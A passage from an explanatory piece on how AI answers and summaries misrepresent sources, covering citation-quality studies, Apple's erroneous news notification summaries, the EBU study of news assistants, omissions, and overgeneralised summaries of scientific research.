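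Suppose an answer about the invented drug trial said "Twice as many patients improved on the drug, and side effects were rare", and cited the trial report. The citation is precise because the report supports the first claim, but the sentence isn't covered because the report doesn't mention side effects. An answer full of unsupported claims can therefore have perfect precision, so coverage matters more to a reader.

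Liu and colleagues had a stricter rule for precision. They counted a partially supporting citation as precise only if all the citations on the sentence together fully supported it and none did so alone. The side-effects citation would fail that test. Their well-known result from early 2023 was that 74.5% of citations in four search chatbots were precise and 51.5% of sentences were covered. That precision figure isn't directly comparable with the ones below.

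The fifth measure was time to verify, how long a worker took to decide whether a sentence's citations covered it. Some workers read faster than others, so the researchers divided each time by the same worker's average for quoted sentences. If a worker averaged 20 seconds on quoted sentences and took 30 on a paraphrased one, the paraphrased sentence would score 1.5.

### What rewording cost

Paraphrasing a quoted answer increased the time readers needed to verify a sentence by more than 40%. Entailed and abstractive answers took even longer, and sentences from GPT-4 with Vertex took about three times as long as quoted ones.

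| Kind of answer | Words per answer | Citations per cited sentence | Sentences fully covered | Sentences with correct but incomplete citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 57 | 1.19 | 90% | 3% |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 1.33 | 89% | 7% |
| Entailed | 33 | 1.90 | 85% | 10% |
| Abstractive | 38 | 1.75 | 76% | 12% |
| GPT-4 with Vertex | 34 | 3.14 | 43% | 12% |
| Gemini | 48 | 1.00 | 17% | 9% |

(The last two columns are worked out from the study's counts of failed sentences. Its published average for Gemini's coverage is a little lower, at 15.0%.)

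Sentences with more citations usually take longer to check, which complicates the comparison. Sentences from GPT-4 with Vertex had 2.6 times as many citations as quoted ones, so much of the threefold increase may have little to do with wording. The 40% increase for paraphrased answers is stronger evidence. Those answers were about as long as quoted ones and had only 12% more citations per sentence, so rewording probably accounts for most of the extra time. Citation counts also don't seem to explain the whole pattern, because Gemini never gave more than one citation per sentence, yet its sentences took longer to check than those in any of the answers built from quotes. Unsupported sentences take longer to judge, but they don't explain the trend either, since it also appeared among fully supported sentences.

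However, the guidelines favoured quotation by telling workers to trust that every quote was word for word, so they only had to check that it wasn't out of context. That is realistic if software has already matched the quotes against the source. Readers of the Ars Technica article had no such guarantee and would have had to search for each quote themselves, which would use up some of the time that quotation saves.

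Coverage hardly differed between quoted and paraphrased answers, but the failures were of different kinds. Two thirds of the uncovered sentences in quoted answers had no citation, which a reader can see at a glance. Most of the uncovered sentences in paraphrased answers had a citation that supported only part of the sentence. A reader has to open the source and check each claim to discover this.

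These times are for single sentences. Whole entailed answers took as long to check as whole quoted ones, or longer, even though entailed answers are much shorter. This comparison is noisy because it includes only answers with a citation on every sentence, and those may have been the easiest to cite.

Perceived usefulness rose as coverage fell. Extractive answers got the lowest ratings, quoted answers did better, and entailed answers better still. The size of the increase is hard to interpret. Worledge and colleagues put it at over 200% between the extractive answers and GPT-4 with Vertex, but the largest possible increase on a scale from 1 to 3 is 200%, so they presumably rescaled the ratings. The workers also rated only whether an answer *seemed* satisfying. They often couldn't tell whether it was right, and nobody tested whether they could use it.

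Liu and colleagues had found a similar pattern, with a correlation of −0.96 between citation precision and perceived usefulness, but this rests on the averages of only four chatbots, whose usefulness ratings all lay between 4.34 and 4.62 out of 5. Their explanation, that copying from sources makes citations more precise but answers less useful, is still plausible. Bing Chat, which had the most precise citations and the lowest usefulness rating, tended to copy or closely paraphrase web pages. When they asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied well-supported statements about biological evolution instead.

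### An answer for a third-grader

One question was a request to explain the hierarchy of the Episcopal Church to a third-grader, a child of about eight. The quoted answer used words such as "bicameral" and "synodical", so it was no use to a child. The paraphrased answer replaced those words. The table compares the main parts of the two versions, using the same two entailment tests as before.

| Source | Paraphrased answer | Does the source entail the paraphrase? | Does the paraphrase entail the source? |
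|---|---|---|---|
| "puts an emphasis on shared authority" | "focuses on everyone having a say in how things are run" | No | No |
| "both episcopal and synodical governance" | "leaders making decisions and groups of people coming together to decide things" | Yes | No |
| "governed by a bicameral General Convention" | "led by a big meeting called the General Convention" | Nearly | No |
| A House of Bishops and a House of Deputies | "two main groups", one of bishops and one of deputies | Yes | Nearly |

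None of the four strictly meets the condition for a paraphrase, Q ⇔ u. The second is a compression, because "episcopal" means government by bishops and "leaders" need not be bishops. The third omits that the convention has two houses, though the next sentence includes this. A parent would probably accept both.

The first one is a mistake. Bishops and deputies can share authority while ordinary members have no vote, so shared authority doesn't mean everyone has a say. The reverse doesn't hold either, because a church could consult all its members and leave every decision to one person.

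The entailed answer went further, describing the church as "like a big team that makes decisions together" and finishing with "They work together to make sure everyone agrees". The cited quote doesn't support that ending, because people who share authority can disagree and settle it by a vote. A child would also learn very little from this answer about hierarchy, the subject of the question. Worledge and colleagues use the example to show the value of rewording, and the simpler versions are easier to read. But the example also shows that an answer labeled "entailed" can make claims that don't follow from the quote it cites.

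Checking the paraphrase takes longer partly because the reader has to understand both versions. Someone who doesn't know what "synodical" means can still confirm that a quotation is exact, but they have to look the word up to judge the paraphrase.

Even a much smaller change of wording can alter a claim, because near-synonyms often differ in how much they cover or how certain they sound. The researchers' prompts contain sample paraphrases for GPT-4 to imitate, and one of these, about treating blisters, changes the source's claims in two places. The source says a blister with white or yellow fluid "may be infected", but the paraphrase calls the colour "indicative of an infection", which is a little stronger. The source also says to wash your hands before piercing the blister, and the paraphrase adds the sensible advice to wash them afterwards too.

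In another sample, the claim gets weaker with each version. The source describes hyaluronic acid, a skincare ingredient, as "proven" to help wounds heal faster. In the paraphrase it "has been shown" to do so, and in the entailed version it "may". The last version would pass a coverage check, because something proven to work also may work, but a reader would think the evidence was much weaker than the source claims.

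Harmless substitutions also take readers time to check. Gemini called the head of an Indian legislative council the "Chairperson" where the source had "Chairman", and a worker marked the citation as wrong. The researchers disagreed, because people use the two titles interchangeably for this office. A reader who doesn't know this can't learn it from the cited page.

### Choosing the quotes before writing

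Precision was between 95% and 100% for all the answers built from quotes, even the abstractive ones, and clearly lower for Vertex and Gemini. The researchers also reviewed citations that the workers had marked as imprecise in four of the systems, and they rejected 48 of the 136 marks. Some workers had ignored the context, for instance, or failed a citation because it didn't support the whole sentence. This is a reminder that the workers were trained but not expert. The remaining errors still leave a large gap:

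| System | Citations in the sample | Faulty citations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 1,383 | 3 | 0.2% |
| Entailed | 998 | 23 | 2.3% |
| Gemini | 244 | 28 | 11.5% |
| GPT-4 with Vertex | 193 | 34 | 17.6% |

All three faulty quotations were out of context. One answer included a quotation that property is a legal right in India but not a fundamental one. The words were exact, but they came from one of the statements in a multiple-choice question that asked which were correct.

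An answer written from chosen quotes has the advantage that its sources are known before the writing starts. The paraphrased, entailed and abstractive answers also got their citations after they were written, but GPT-4 only had to pick from the handful of quotes it had just rewritten.

Post-hoc citation is a harder search because the software must find passages that entail the sentence, but it usually starts with ones that only resemble it. About 70% of the faulty citations from Vertex and Gemini shared keywords with the sentence without supporting it. For example, Vertex cited a style guide for International Organization for Standardization documents for a sentence on the purpose of plain English. Both discussed making writing easy to understand, but the guide wasn't about plain English.

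Some sentences also need two sources at once. If one page names a woman's mother and another names the mother's father, a reader needs both to identify the woman's maternal grandfather. Software that scores each page separately will reject both. Testing combinations instead quickly takes a lot of computation, since ten candidate passages can be combined in 1,023 ways.

The comparison with Vertex isn't a clean test of this explanation, because GPT-4 wrote those answers from memory and some of its claims may have had no support in any passage the search found. Saxena and colleagues got a more favourable result for post-hoc citation when they used the same small model for most of their methods. On one set of questions, their most advanced post-hoc method found 75% of the expected citations, against 37% for a method that cited while writing, and was also more accurate. On a set of claims to verify,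 the method that cited while writing was more accurate (94% against 75%) but found only 27% of the expected citations, against 74%. They didn't test writing from quotes chosen in advance. Together, the two studies suggest that citing while writing isn't enough, and that choosing the passages first helps more.

*Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built around that idea. The model first copies out the relevant pieces of the documents, and software drops any piece it can't find there. The model then sorts the remaining pieces into groups, one for each planned sentence, and writes each sentence from its group. That group serves as the sentence's citation, so the system doesn't have to search for a source afterward. However, the model has to run several times, which makes the system slower and more expensive.

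The researchers compared this with a method that cites whole documents. With the shorter citations, people needed 22 seconds instead of 47 to check a summary, and 35 instead of 59 to check an answer to a question. They probably saved most of that time by having less to read, since the citations were about 11 times shorter for summaries and 45 times shorter for answers.

Shorter citations can also omit supporting details. The share of sentences with full support rose from 87.6% to 94.4% for answers but fell from 89.3% to 79.9% for summaries. Of the 109 unsupported sentences Slobodkin and colleagues examined, about 42% had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence or the one next to it. A reader who finds only part of a claim in a highlighted passage should therefore read a line or two on either side before rejecting the claim.

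All these systems date from 2024 or use models from that time, so their scores are out of date. Later sections give more recent ones. Newer systems face the same difficulty of finding several passages that together support a finished sentence, although better models will handle it better.

### Which kind of answer suits which task

Quotations are the quickest to check and the least likely to have faulty citations, but a reworded answer is sometimes more useful. In the samples Worledge and colleagues examined, 19% to 31% of quoted answers, depending on the kind of question, did not get the top usefulness rating. In those cases, the entailed version got the top rating about 90% of the time, and the paraphrased version about 65%.

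Many of the weak quoted answers were too long. Someone who asked how often to check their blood sugar got nine quotations, including one about pricking a finger and another about putting blood on a test strip. For questions that required several facts, such as whether the directors of two films came from the same country, the quoted answer often gave the facts but left out the conclusion. Quotations can also be confusing without an introduction. When someone asked what happened to the fourth member of Destiny's Child, the answer was a string of sentences from an interview with the singer LaTavia Roberson. It began "I never left Destiny's Child" and didn't identify who "I" was.

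The researchers' advice depends on how much is at stake and whether the source is already in a suitable form. They recommend extractive or quoted answers for lawyers looking for relevant documents, doctors reading patient histories and scientists looking for papers, because these readers can understand the original wording and mistakes can have serious consequences. They recommend abstractive answers for slogans, gift ideas and other low-stakes work, where hardly anyone needs to check the answers.

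Rewording is difficult when the source has to be reworded but mistakes are costly, such as when explaining medical records to patients or contracts to people without legal training. Worledge and colleagues suggest paraphrased or entailed answers for these cases, but they admit that neither is good enough yet and that an expert still has to check the result. The patient is badly placed to check it, because they would have to understand the original wording that was too difficult for them.

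They also suggest quoting the most important statements in an answer and rewording the rest, as journalists do. An answer about the drug trial could quote the sentence with the results for both groups and explain in plain words what a placebo is. The reader could then check the figures quickly and would need more time only for the explanation.

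## News summaries and what compression leaves out

The shortest answers in Worledge and colleagues' experiment averaged 33 words. Apple's notification summaries often cover a news story in fewer than ten. A language model condenses the alerts a user has missed from an app into one message. The feature is part of Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI tools, which reached British iPhones in December 2024. Within days, some BBC News users saw a message that included "Luigi Mangione shoots himself".

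An Apple Intelligence summary of BBC news falsely said that Mangione had shot himself, which the BBC had never reported. Police had arrested him over the murder of Brian Thompson, the head of an American health insurer. The BBC complained to Apple but said the summary's other two items, about Syria and South Korea, were accurate. heise online's *False information from Apple Intelligence* points out that it isn't clear what the original headline was, so the cause of the error is hard to trace.

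Other cases are easier to reconstruct. In November, a summary of New York Times alerts reportedly included "Netanyahu arrested", although the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for his arrest. In January, after the darts player Luke Littler won a semi-final, a summary stated that he "won PDC World Championship". The BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final* also shows a summary from the BBC's sport app that correctly stated Littler had yet to play the final. The next item in that summary was "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay". Nadal is Spanish, and the story seems to have been about João Lucas Reis da Silva, who is Brazilian.

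These summaries are failed compressions, because their sources don't entail them. A user could have caught any of the errors in seconds by opening the original alert. The BBC was in a worse position because each phone summarises its own mix of alerts. Most users probably see different summaries, so a newsroom can't review what appears under its name.

Apple first responded to the December complaint in January, promising an update to make the AI's role clearer. Critics wanted more, and later that month the company turned the feature off for news and entertainment apps, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. The feature returned in a test version of iOS 26 in July 2025. According to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025), the new version lets users choose which kinds of app to summarise and shows news summaries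 in italics, with a note that Apple Intelligence wrote them. The news option also has a warning in red, which AppleInsider reproduces: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information." 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new* confirms that the final release of iOS 26 included the feature.

### How AI assistants answered news questions

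In October 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a much larger study, this time of full answers to news questions. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real searches, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. The organisers hid the assistants' names, and 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers. They called an issue "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader.

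| What the journalists rated | Answers with a significant issue |
|---|---|
| Sourcing: do the cited sources support the claims? | 31% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% |
| Context: does a non-expert get enough to understand the answer? | 14% |
| Opinion: is it clear what is opinion and what is fact? | 6% |
| Editorialising: does the answer add opinions that readers may credit to the broadcaster? | 6% of the 2,221 answers that used its content |
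| Direct quotations only | 12% of the 1,053 answers that had any |
| Any of these | 45% |

Gemini raised the overall figure because 72% of its answers had significant sourcing problems. The ratings for context and opinion are more relevant to compression. Copilot gave the shortest answers, and 23% of them had significant context problems, compared with 10% to 13% for the other assistants. The Swedish broadcaster SVT thought the short answers were probably the reason.

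These ratings involve a lot of judgment, and the raters worked for the organisations whose reporting the assistants used. The share of answers with significant context problems ranged from 4% at one broadcaster to 24% at another. Differences in language and in how strict the raters were may each explain some of that range.

The BBC had run a similar test on answers from December 2024. Between its two rounds, the share of answers with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with significant context problems fell from 22% to 13%. Some of the improvement may have come from the organisers having to choose questions further ahead the second time, so fewer were likely to be about breaking news, which assistants handle badly.

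ChatGPT was still running on GPT-4o when the broadcasters collected their answers, so the exact rates are out of date, but the EBU was still citing those rates in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). In *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, Jordaan (2026) describes audits in which chatbots could get the facts right but still fail on context and judgment. If that is the general trend, omissions will make up a growing share of the remaining errors.

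### Five ways compression changes a claim

The EBU study and the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which catalogues the errors the study found, contain real examples of each operation below. The middle column paraphrases the source.

| Operation | Source | AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a qualifier | Researchers recorded 219 weather disasters and had enough data to study 29. Climate change had intensified 25 of those 29. | Of the "219 analyzed extreme weather events in 2024, climate change intensified 25" (ChatGPT) |
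| Dropping who said it | NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history, the Czech politician Alexandr Vondra said in an interview. | "Membership in the alliance provides the best security guarantees in modern history" (Copilot) |
| Merging two events | Police began a new investigation while Peter Sullivan was appealing against his murder conviction. The court then quashed the conviction. | "Following his exoneration, Merseyside Police have reopened the investigation" (ChatGPT) |
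| Joining passages from different dates | A bird flu vaccine trial is under way in Oxford (article from 2006). | "A vaccine trial is underway in Oxford" (Copilot, in an answer about the risk in 2025) |
| Turning a reported allegation into fact | The White House says its tariffs match those that other countries charge. | The US is "imposing tariffs equivalent to those applied by its trading partners" (Copilot) |

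ChatGPT's sentence about the weather suggests that climate change intensified about 11% of the disasters, but the source's figure is 86% of those that researchers could study. The word "analyzed" makes the sentence false, because researchers analysed only 29 disasters. Suppose ChatGPT had instead written "Researchers found that climate change intensified 25 of the 219 disasters recorded in 2024". That sentence follows from the source, so it would pass a support check, but it would mislead readers just as badly. They would assume that researchers had studied the other 194 and found no such effect, when nobody had studied 190 of them.

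If an assistant shortens "Vondra said that NATO provides the best guarantees" to "NATO provides the best guarantees," it presents a politician's opinion as fact. The original sentence could be true even if NATO didn't provide the best guarantees. The shortened version still closely matches the source, so a hurried reader who compares only the wording will probably accept it. An assistant can also attribute a statement to the wrong source. Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an analysis of wildfire risk that came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London.

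The tariff example also omits who made the claim, but here the speaker had an interest in the claim and several economists had refuted it. A reader who saw "the White House says" would know to look for the other side.

Merging can change the order of events and therefore who looks responsible. The BBC journalist who rated the Sullivan answer called it "materially unfair to Merseyside Police", presumably because it implies the police waited for the court before looking for the real killer.

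The vaccine sentence may have been accurate in 2006, but copying it unchanged into an answer 19 years later makes it wrong, because "is underway" now refers to 2025. The Finnish broadcaster Yle found that assistants often combined articles published at different times. Sometimes a reader can see this in the answer itself. One Copilot answer to the Dutch broadcaster NOS contained both the claim that Francis was the current pope and the date of his death, 21 April 2025. Usually, though, the reader has to open the source and look for its date.

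(Summaries of scientific studies have a further problem, which the next section covers: they often widen the findings.)

### Omissions that sentence-by-sentence checks miss

In most of these examples, a reader who opens the source can find the missing speaker, date or number near the words the assistant used. Omissions are harder to find when the assistant leaves out a whole part of the source. Copilot answered a question about China's exports using an article about a radio debate between two opposing views, but mentioned only one of them. Its answer about the recovery of the sunken yacht Bayesian left out the death of a diver, which had significantly delayed the work. A reader could check each sentence of such an answer against its source, find them all supported, and still be misled.

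Suppose the report on the invented drug trial had a page on side effects, which recorded liver damage in six patients on the drug. If a summary falsely claimed that the drug had no side effects, a reader could search the report for "side effects" and find that page. If the summary didn't mention side effects, the reader would have no claim to check and no obvious word to search for. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, write that missing information "leaves no output span to inspect". A reader could check the claims in a three-sentence summary of a 200-sentence report with three searches, but finding what the summary left out would mean reading all 200 sentences and deciding which of them matter.

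Noticing an omission also takes some knowledge of the subject. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts reviewed answers to questions about research papers. One answer discussed computing requirements sensibly but left out the paper's central point, that the number of possible combinations grows exponentially and drives those requirements. A reader who didn't know the paper would have had little reason to suspect that anything was missing.

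Automatic checkers don't necessarily catch omissions, and some are instructed to ignore them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reproduces the instructions for a language model that checks AI-written medical notes in a working product. Under these instructions, information missing from the note is not an error, and the model must not flag it. This rule is reasonable because every summary leaves out most of its source, and a checker that flagged each missing detail would reject them all. The researchers also tried instructing the model to flag only clinically significant omissions, such as a diagnosis, a medication or an allergy that matters to the patient's care. That rule is better, but someone has to write such a list for every field.

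Some patterns of omission appear only across many summaries. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* reports a test of Apple's summary model on 200 generated news stories. The summaries mentioned the main character's ethnicity 53% of the time when the character was White, 64% when the character was Black, and over 80% when the character was Hispanic or Asian. Leaving out a person's ethnicity is usually fine in a single summary, so a reader who compares one summary with its whole source won't see the pattern.

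### Making omissions easier to find

Linking each phrase in a summary to its source passage helps readers find omitted details that appear near that passage. A link from "25" to the sentence about the 29 disasters would immediately show the reader the problem. Links would not help readers find the missing side of the radio debate, because the summary has no phrase about it to link from. A later section covers tests of these links with readers.

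A short statement of scope, such as "This covers the trial's results but not its side effects", can help readers know what to look for elsewhere. Apple's italics and label show that software wrote the summary, but not what it left out. The model can also misstate the scope, but readers can often check it against the source's headings.

The most direct way to find omissions is to list the source's main points and look for each one in the summary. *OmitEHR* (Lin, 2026) automates this for hospital records, where evaluations have found that omissions are the most common failure of AI summaries. The program learns from summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were widespread, and it predicts which sentences in a patient's notes a clinician would include. It then lists the important ones that the AI summary doesn't cover, so a doctor can review a short list instead of the whole record.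 The program takes under 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 cents per summary. But because it learns what clinicians usually mention, it may miss a fact that is important because it is unusual.

Karkehabadi and colleagues test whether a summary covers a chosen fact, one fact at a time. They change the fact in the source, leave the summary as it is, and measure how much less probable the summary becomes under a language model. If the trial report said 52 patients improved instead of 40, a summary containing "40 improved" would become much less probable, while one without the number would hardly be affected. They tried this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, where one summary in each pair covered the fact and the other omitted it. The signal was useful but also depended on wording, so a summary that covers a fact in unusual words could look as if it omitted it. The method also requires someone to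 choose which facts to test.

A reader without such tools can still check each sentence by asking who said it, when, and out of how many. Those questions would have exposed the problem in four of the five examples in the table, and asking which event came first would have exposed the Sullivan error. To find a missing side effect or a second opinion, the reader has to at least skim the rest of the source.

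### The case for short summaries

Most people who use summaries do so because they are not going to read the source. Apple says its feature is meant partly to reduce interruptions and help people see which alerts matter. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. For the others, the alternative to an incomplete summary may be no information. Thorough checking is also unrealistic, since journalists in the EBU study reported that a single answer could take several hours to check, far longer than reading a few articles.

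This defence works well when a summary helps someone decide what to read, but less well when the summary replaces the article. If the summary of the radio debate leaves out one side, a reader who opens the article will soon find it. But in a BBC survey that the EBU cites, just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately, and people with that much trust have little reason to read the article.

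Most of the errors in this section could have been fixed in very little space, so the need to be brief doesn't excuse them. "Netanyahu arrest warrant" is one word longer than "Netanyahu arrested". Adding "Vondra said" or "in 2006" takes two words. But including the other side of a debate takes at least another sentence, and a notification may not have room for it.

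## Summaries of scientific studies that generalise too far

Summaries of research often leave out the details that limit a finding to the people studied, so the finding reads like a claim about everyone. In one clinical trial, the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A summary generated by Llama 3.3, a model from Meta, described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary left out the dose, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and added a claim about safety that wasn't in the paper's conclusion.

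Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, took this example from the 4,900 summaries they collected from ten models. They started with four models that were popular in January 2024 and added six newer ones in March 2025. Most of the summaries were of abstracts, the short overviews at the top of scientific articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from four leading medical journals and half from journals that cover many sciences, such as *Nature* and *Science*. Another 600 summaries were of 100 full articles about clinical studies.

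Two specialists read each text's description of the results and marked the text "generalised" if they found any of three kinds of wording. A third researcher, who didn't know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them and mostly agreed with the specialists (0.79 to 0.95, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A summary counted as overgeneralising if it was marked "generalised" and its source was not.

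### Three changes of wording

| Change | Original abstract | AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| Past result to present-tense statement | Caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats than avoiding caffeine | Coffee "does not significantly increase" them (ChatGPT-3.5) |
| Measured result to generic statement | Disinformation had effects of stated sizes on "participants' climate change beliefs" | Disinformation "significantly undermines individuals' beliefs in climate change" (ChatGPT-4) |
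| Description to recommendation | The findings "have immediate implications for government communicators" | "government communicators should consider" more formal designs (Claude 2) |

Changing the past tense to the present can turn a deduction into an induction. In the invented drug trial, "Twice as many improved on the drug" follows from the report. "The drug doubles the chance of improvement" is also a claim about future patients. Even if those patients are just like the ones in the trial, and the drug was assigned at random, a trial of this size is compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about 1.2 to 3.2.

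A generic statement, or generic, is a present-tense claim about a whole category with no quantifier such as "some" or "75%". For example, "Patients improve on the drug" is a generic rewrite of "40 of 120 patients improved". Generics don't specify how many members of the category they cover. "Children like sweets" could mean some, most or all children, and a child who hates sweets doesn't refute it. A reader therefore can't tell exactly what the claim is or whether the study supports it.

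Recommendations, such as "The drug is worth prescribing", depend on assumptions. The coding for them was strict. One abstract described its results as "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" for certain heart patients, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered". That counted as a change from description to recommendation, though the abstract's wording was already close to a recommendation.

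### How often the models generalised

The table shows the share of texts with a generalised conclusion among the 100 medical abstracts and their summaries. Some models also got a prompt telling them not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | |
| Claude 2 | 19% | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
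| Llama 2 | 51% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 | 89% | 93% |

The newer models did worse overall, although ChatGPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4 Turbo. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because none of its versions differed significantly from the abstracts. The similar results for Claude 3.7 and ChatGPT-4.5 weaken that recommendation. Claude 3.7 generalised in 40 summaries, and ChatGPT-4.5, which they say did differ significantly, generalised in 41.

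Asking for accuracy made summaries more likely to overgeneralise for every model that got the request except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers suggest, as a guess, that the request works like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant. Length is another possible cause. A whole summary was counted as generalised if it contained one generalised statement, so if the request produced longer summaries, they had more chances to include one. The statistical analysis doesn't adjust for length. The researchers also tried only one wording, so other requests for accuracy might work better. A prompt to take a deep breath and work step by step had no significant effect overall.

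The researchers compared summaries of the full articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries by medical experts in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were about as likely to generalise as the articles themselves. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that the chatbots were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify. The study's figure, 4.85, is a ratio of odds, which is always larger than the ratio of the shares of summaries that generalise when the chatbots' share is higher. The difference can be large. Llama 3.3's odds of generalising were 39 times those of the abstracts, but 89% of its summaries generalised compared with 20% of the abstracts, which is about four and a half times the share.

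### How much the change of tense matters

The increase in generalised conclusions also depended heavily on the source abstracts. In the journals that cover many sciences, 88 of the 100 abstracts already had a generalised conclusion. For the four older models, between 83 and 91 of the summaries of those abstracts had one, so there was almost no overall increase. Nearly all of the study's increase came from the medical abstracts, which were the only ones the newer models summarised. Peters and Chin-Yee mention that leading medical journals commonly prefer the past tense for results, so part of what they measured is models departing from a house style.

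The headline rate effectively measures how often summaries change from past to present tense. Generics are in the present tense by definition, and recommendations usually are too. In the published breakdown for the older models, the number of overgeneralised summaries equals the number that changed from past to present tense for every model and prompt.

Readers may not notice a change from past to present tense. Clelland and Haigh (2025), in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, showed people real news headlines in different forms. "Exercise helped teens quit smoking" seemed as general to them as "Exercise helps teens quit smoking".

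*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) reported a different result from the headline experiment. Its 432 participants, more than half of whom had a graduate or professional degree, read 18 research conclusions in varying forms and rated how widely each applied, on a five-point scale from only the people studied to all people. They rated past-tense versions about a third of a point lower than generics. The gap was larger among psychologists and biomedical researchers than among laypeople, which may explain why the two experiments conflict.

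Changing "improved" to "improves" therefore probably deprives specialists of a useful signal, though many other readers would have generalised from the past tense anyway. Dropping the dose or the length of the trial affects both groups, because neither can recover those details from the summary.

### Evidence from newer models

No one seems to have repeated the full test on the models of late 2026, so the rates in the table are out of date. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch tried the three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did not reliably make the same changes, but the test was informal and used only one article, by Peters and Chin-Yee.

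A larger experiment measured how certain a claim sounds, which is a separate matter from how widely it applies. "The drug may help older people" and "The drug helps older people" cover the same group, but the second is more certain. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had models rewrite single scientific findings as *New York Times* reports and paraphrase single sentences from radiology reports. GPT-5.4 mini then compared the certainty of each pair of texts. (Its verdicts matched the average human rating better than a typical individual rater's did.) The largest models tested from three companies gave these results:

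| Model | News: more certain | News: less certain | Radiology: more certain | Radiology: less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% | 16% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% | 17% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% | 16% | 3% |

In the paraphrasing task, which gave the models no reason to change the tone, all three raised the certainty of findings more often than they lowered it. In the news task, which invited a livelier style, GPT-5.4 mostly made findings sound weaker. On balance the problem persists, but its size and direction depend on the model and the task.

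The two studies also disagree about whether it helps to lower a model's temperature, the setting that controls how much chance affects its choice of words. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend setting it to zero for important summaries, because that cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%. When Belem and colleagues did the same, changes in certainty became more common. Telling models to preserve certainty helped more, but about 40% of rewrites still changed it, making claims more certain about as often as less certain.

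Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked GPT-6 and Claude models whether anyone had already studied a research question. In one answer, GPT-6 Sol also stretched a finding beyond what the researchers had tested. It cited a paper as making a proposed study "difficult to present as new", although the paper covered different privacy settings and used much more of each user's history than the proposed study. Models can do better when checking a claim is a separate task.

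On questions from newly accepted papers, the models claimed 43 times that an earlier paper answered the question or came close, and 34 of those claims were wrong. When Zyskind had the models check the papers separately, with the full text where available, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims. A reader could check a summary in a similar way by asking a model, in a new conversation, to compare one claim with the study's methods. That might catch a missing age limit or dose, though the experiment didn't test summaries.

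### What a reader needs to look up

If a summary generalises from a trial of 240 older people to "The drug helps older people", readers can't check that claim just by rereading the source passage. They also need to know how other older people compare with those in the trial.

| Part of the claim | What to look up | What would weaken the claim |
|---|---|---|
| "The drug" | The dose, how long patients took it and what other medicines they took | Patients improved only at a dose that doctors rarely prescribe |
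| "helps" | What counted as improvement, who judged it, how the trial assigned patients and how many dropped out | Healthier patients were more likely to get the drug |
| "older people" | Where the patients came from, their ages and illnesses, and whom the trial excluded | The trial excluded people with kidney disease, which is common in old age |
| The whole claim | Other trials of the same drug | A larger trial showed no difference |

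A full trial report should have most of the information for the first three rows, usually in the methods section. The last row requires searching for other studies, so this check takes far more work than comparing two sentences.

The reader then has to decide whether the differences matter. If everyone in a drug trial was under 80, the result may or may not hold for someone of 80, depending on how the drug works and how ageing affects it. Two doctors with all the facts could disagree. A reader without medical knowledge can still spot a missing age group, but may have to ask an expert how much it matters.

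Specialists tend to be more cautious than laypeople about how widely a finding applies. In the experiment by Peters and colleagues, biomedical researchers rated generic conclusions about half a point less widely applicable than laypeople did, and psychologists about a third of a point less. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated them more widely applicable than laypeople did, by a quarter of a point and half a point respectively. This is a reason to ask a chatbot for specific facts, such as the patients' ages, rather than rely on its general impression of how far a finding extends.

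### When the source generalises first

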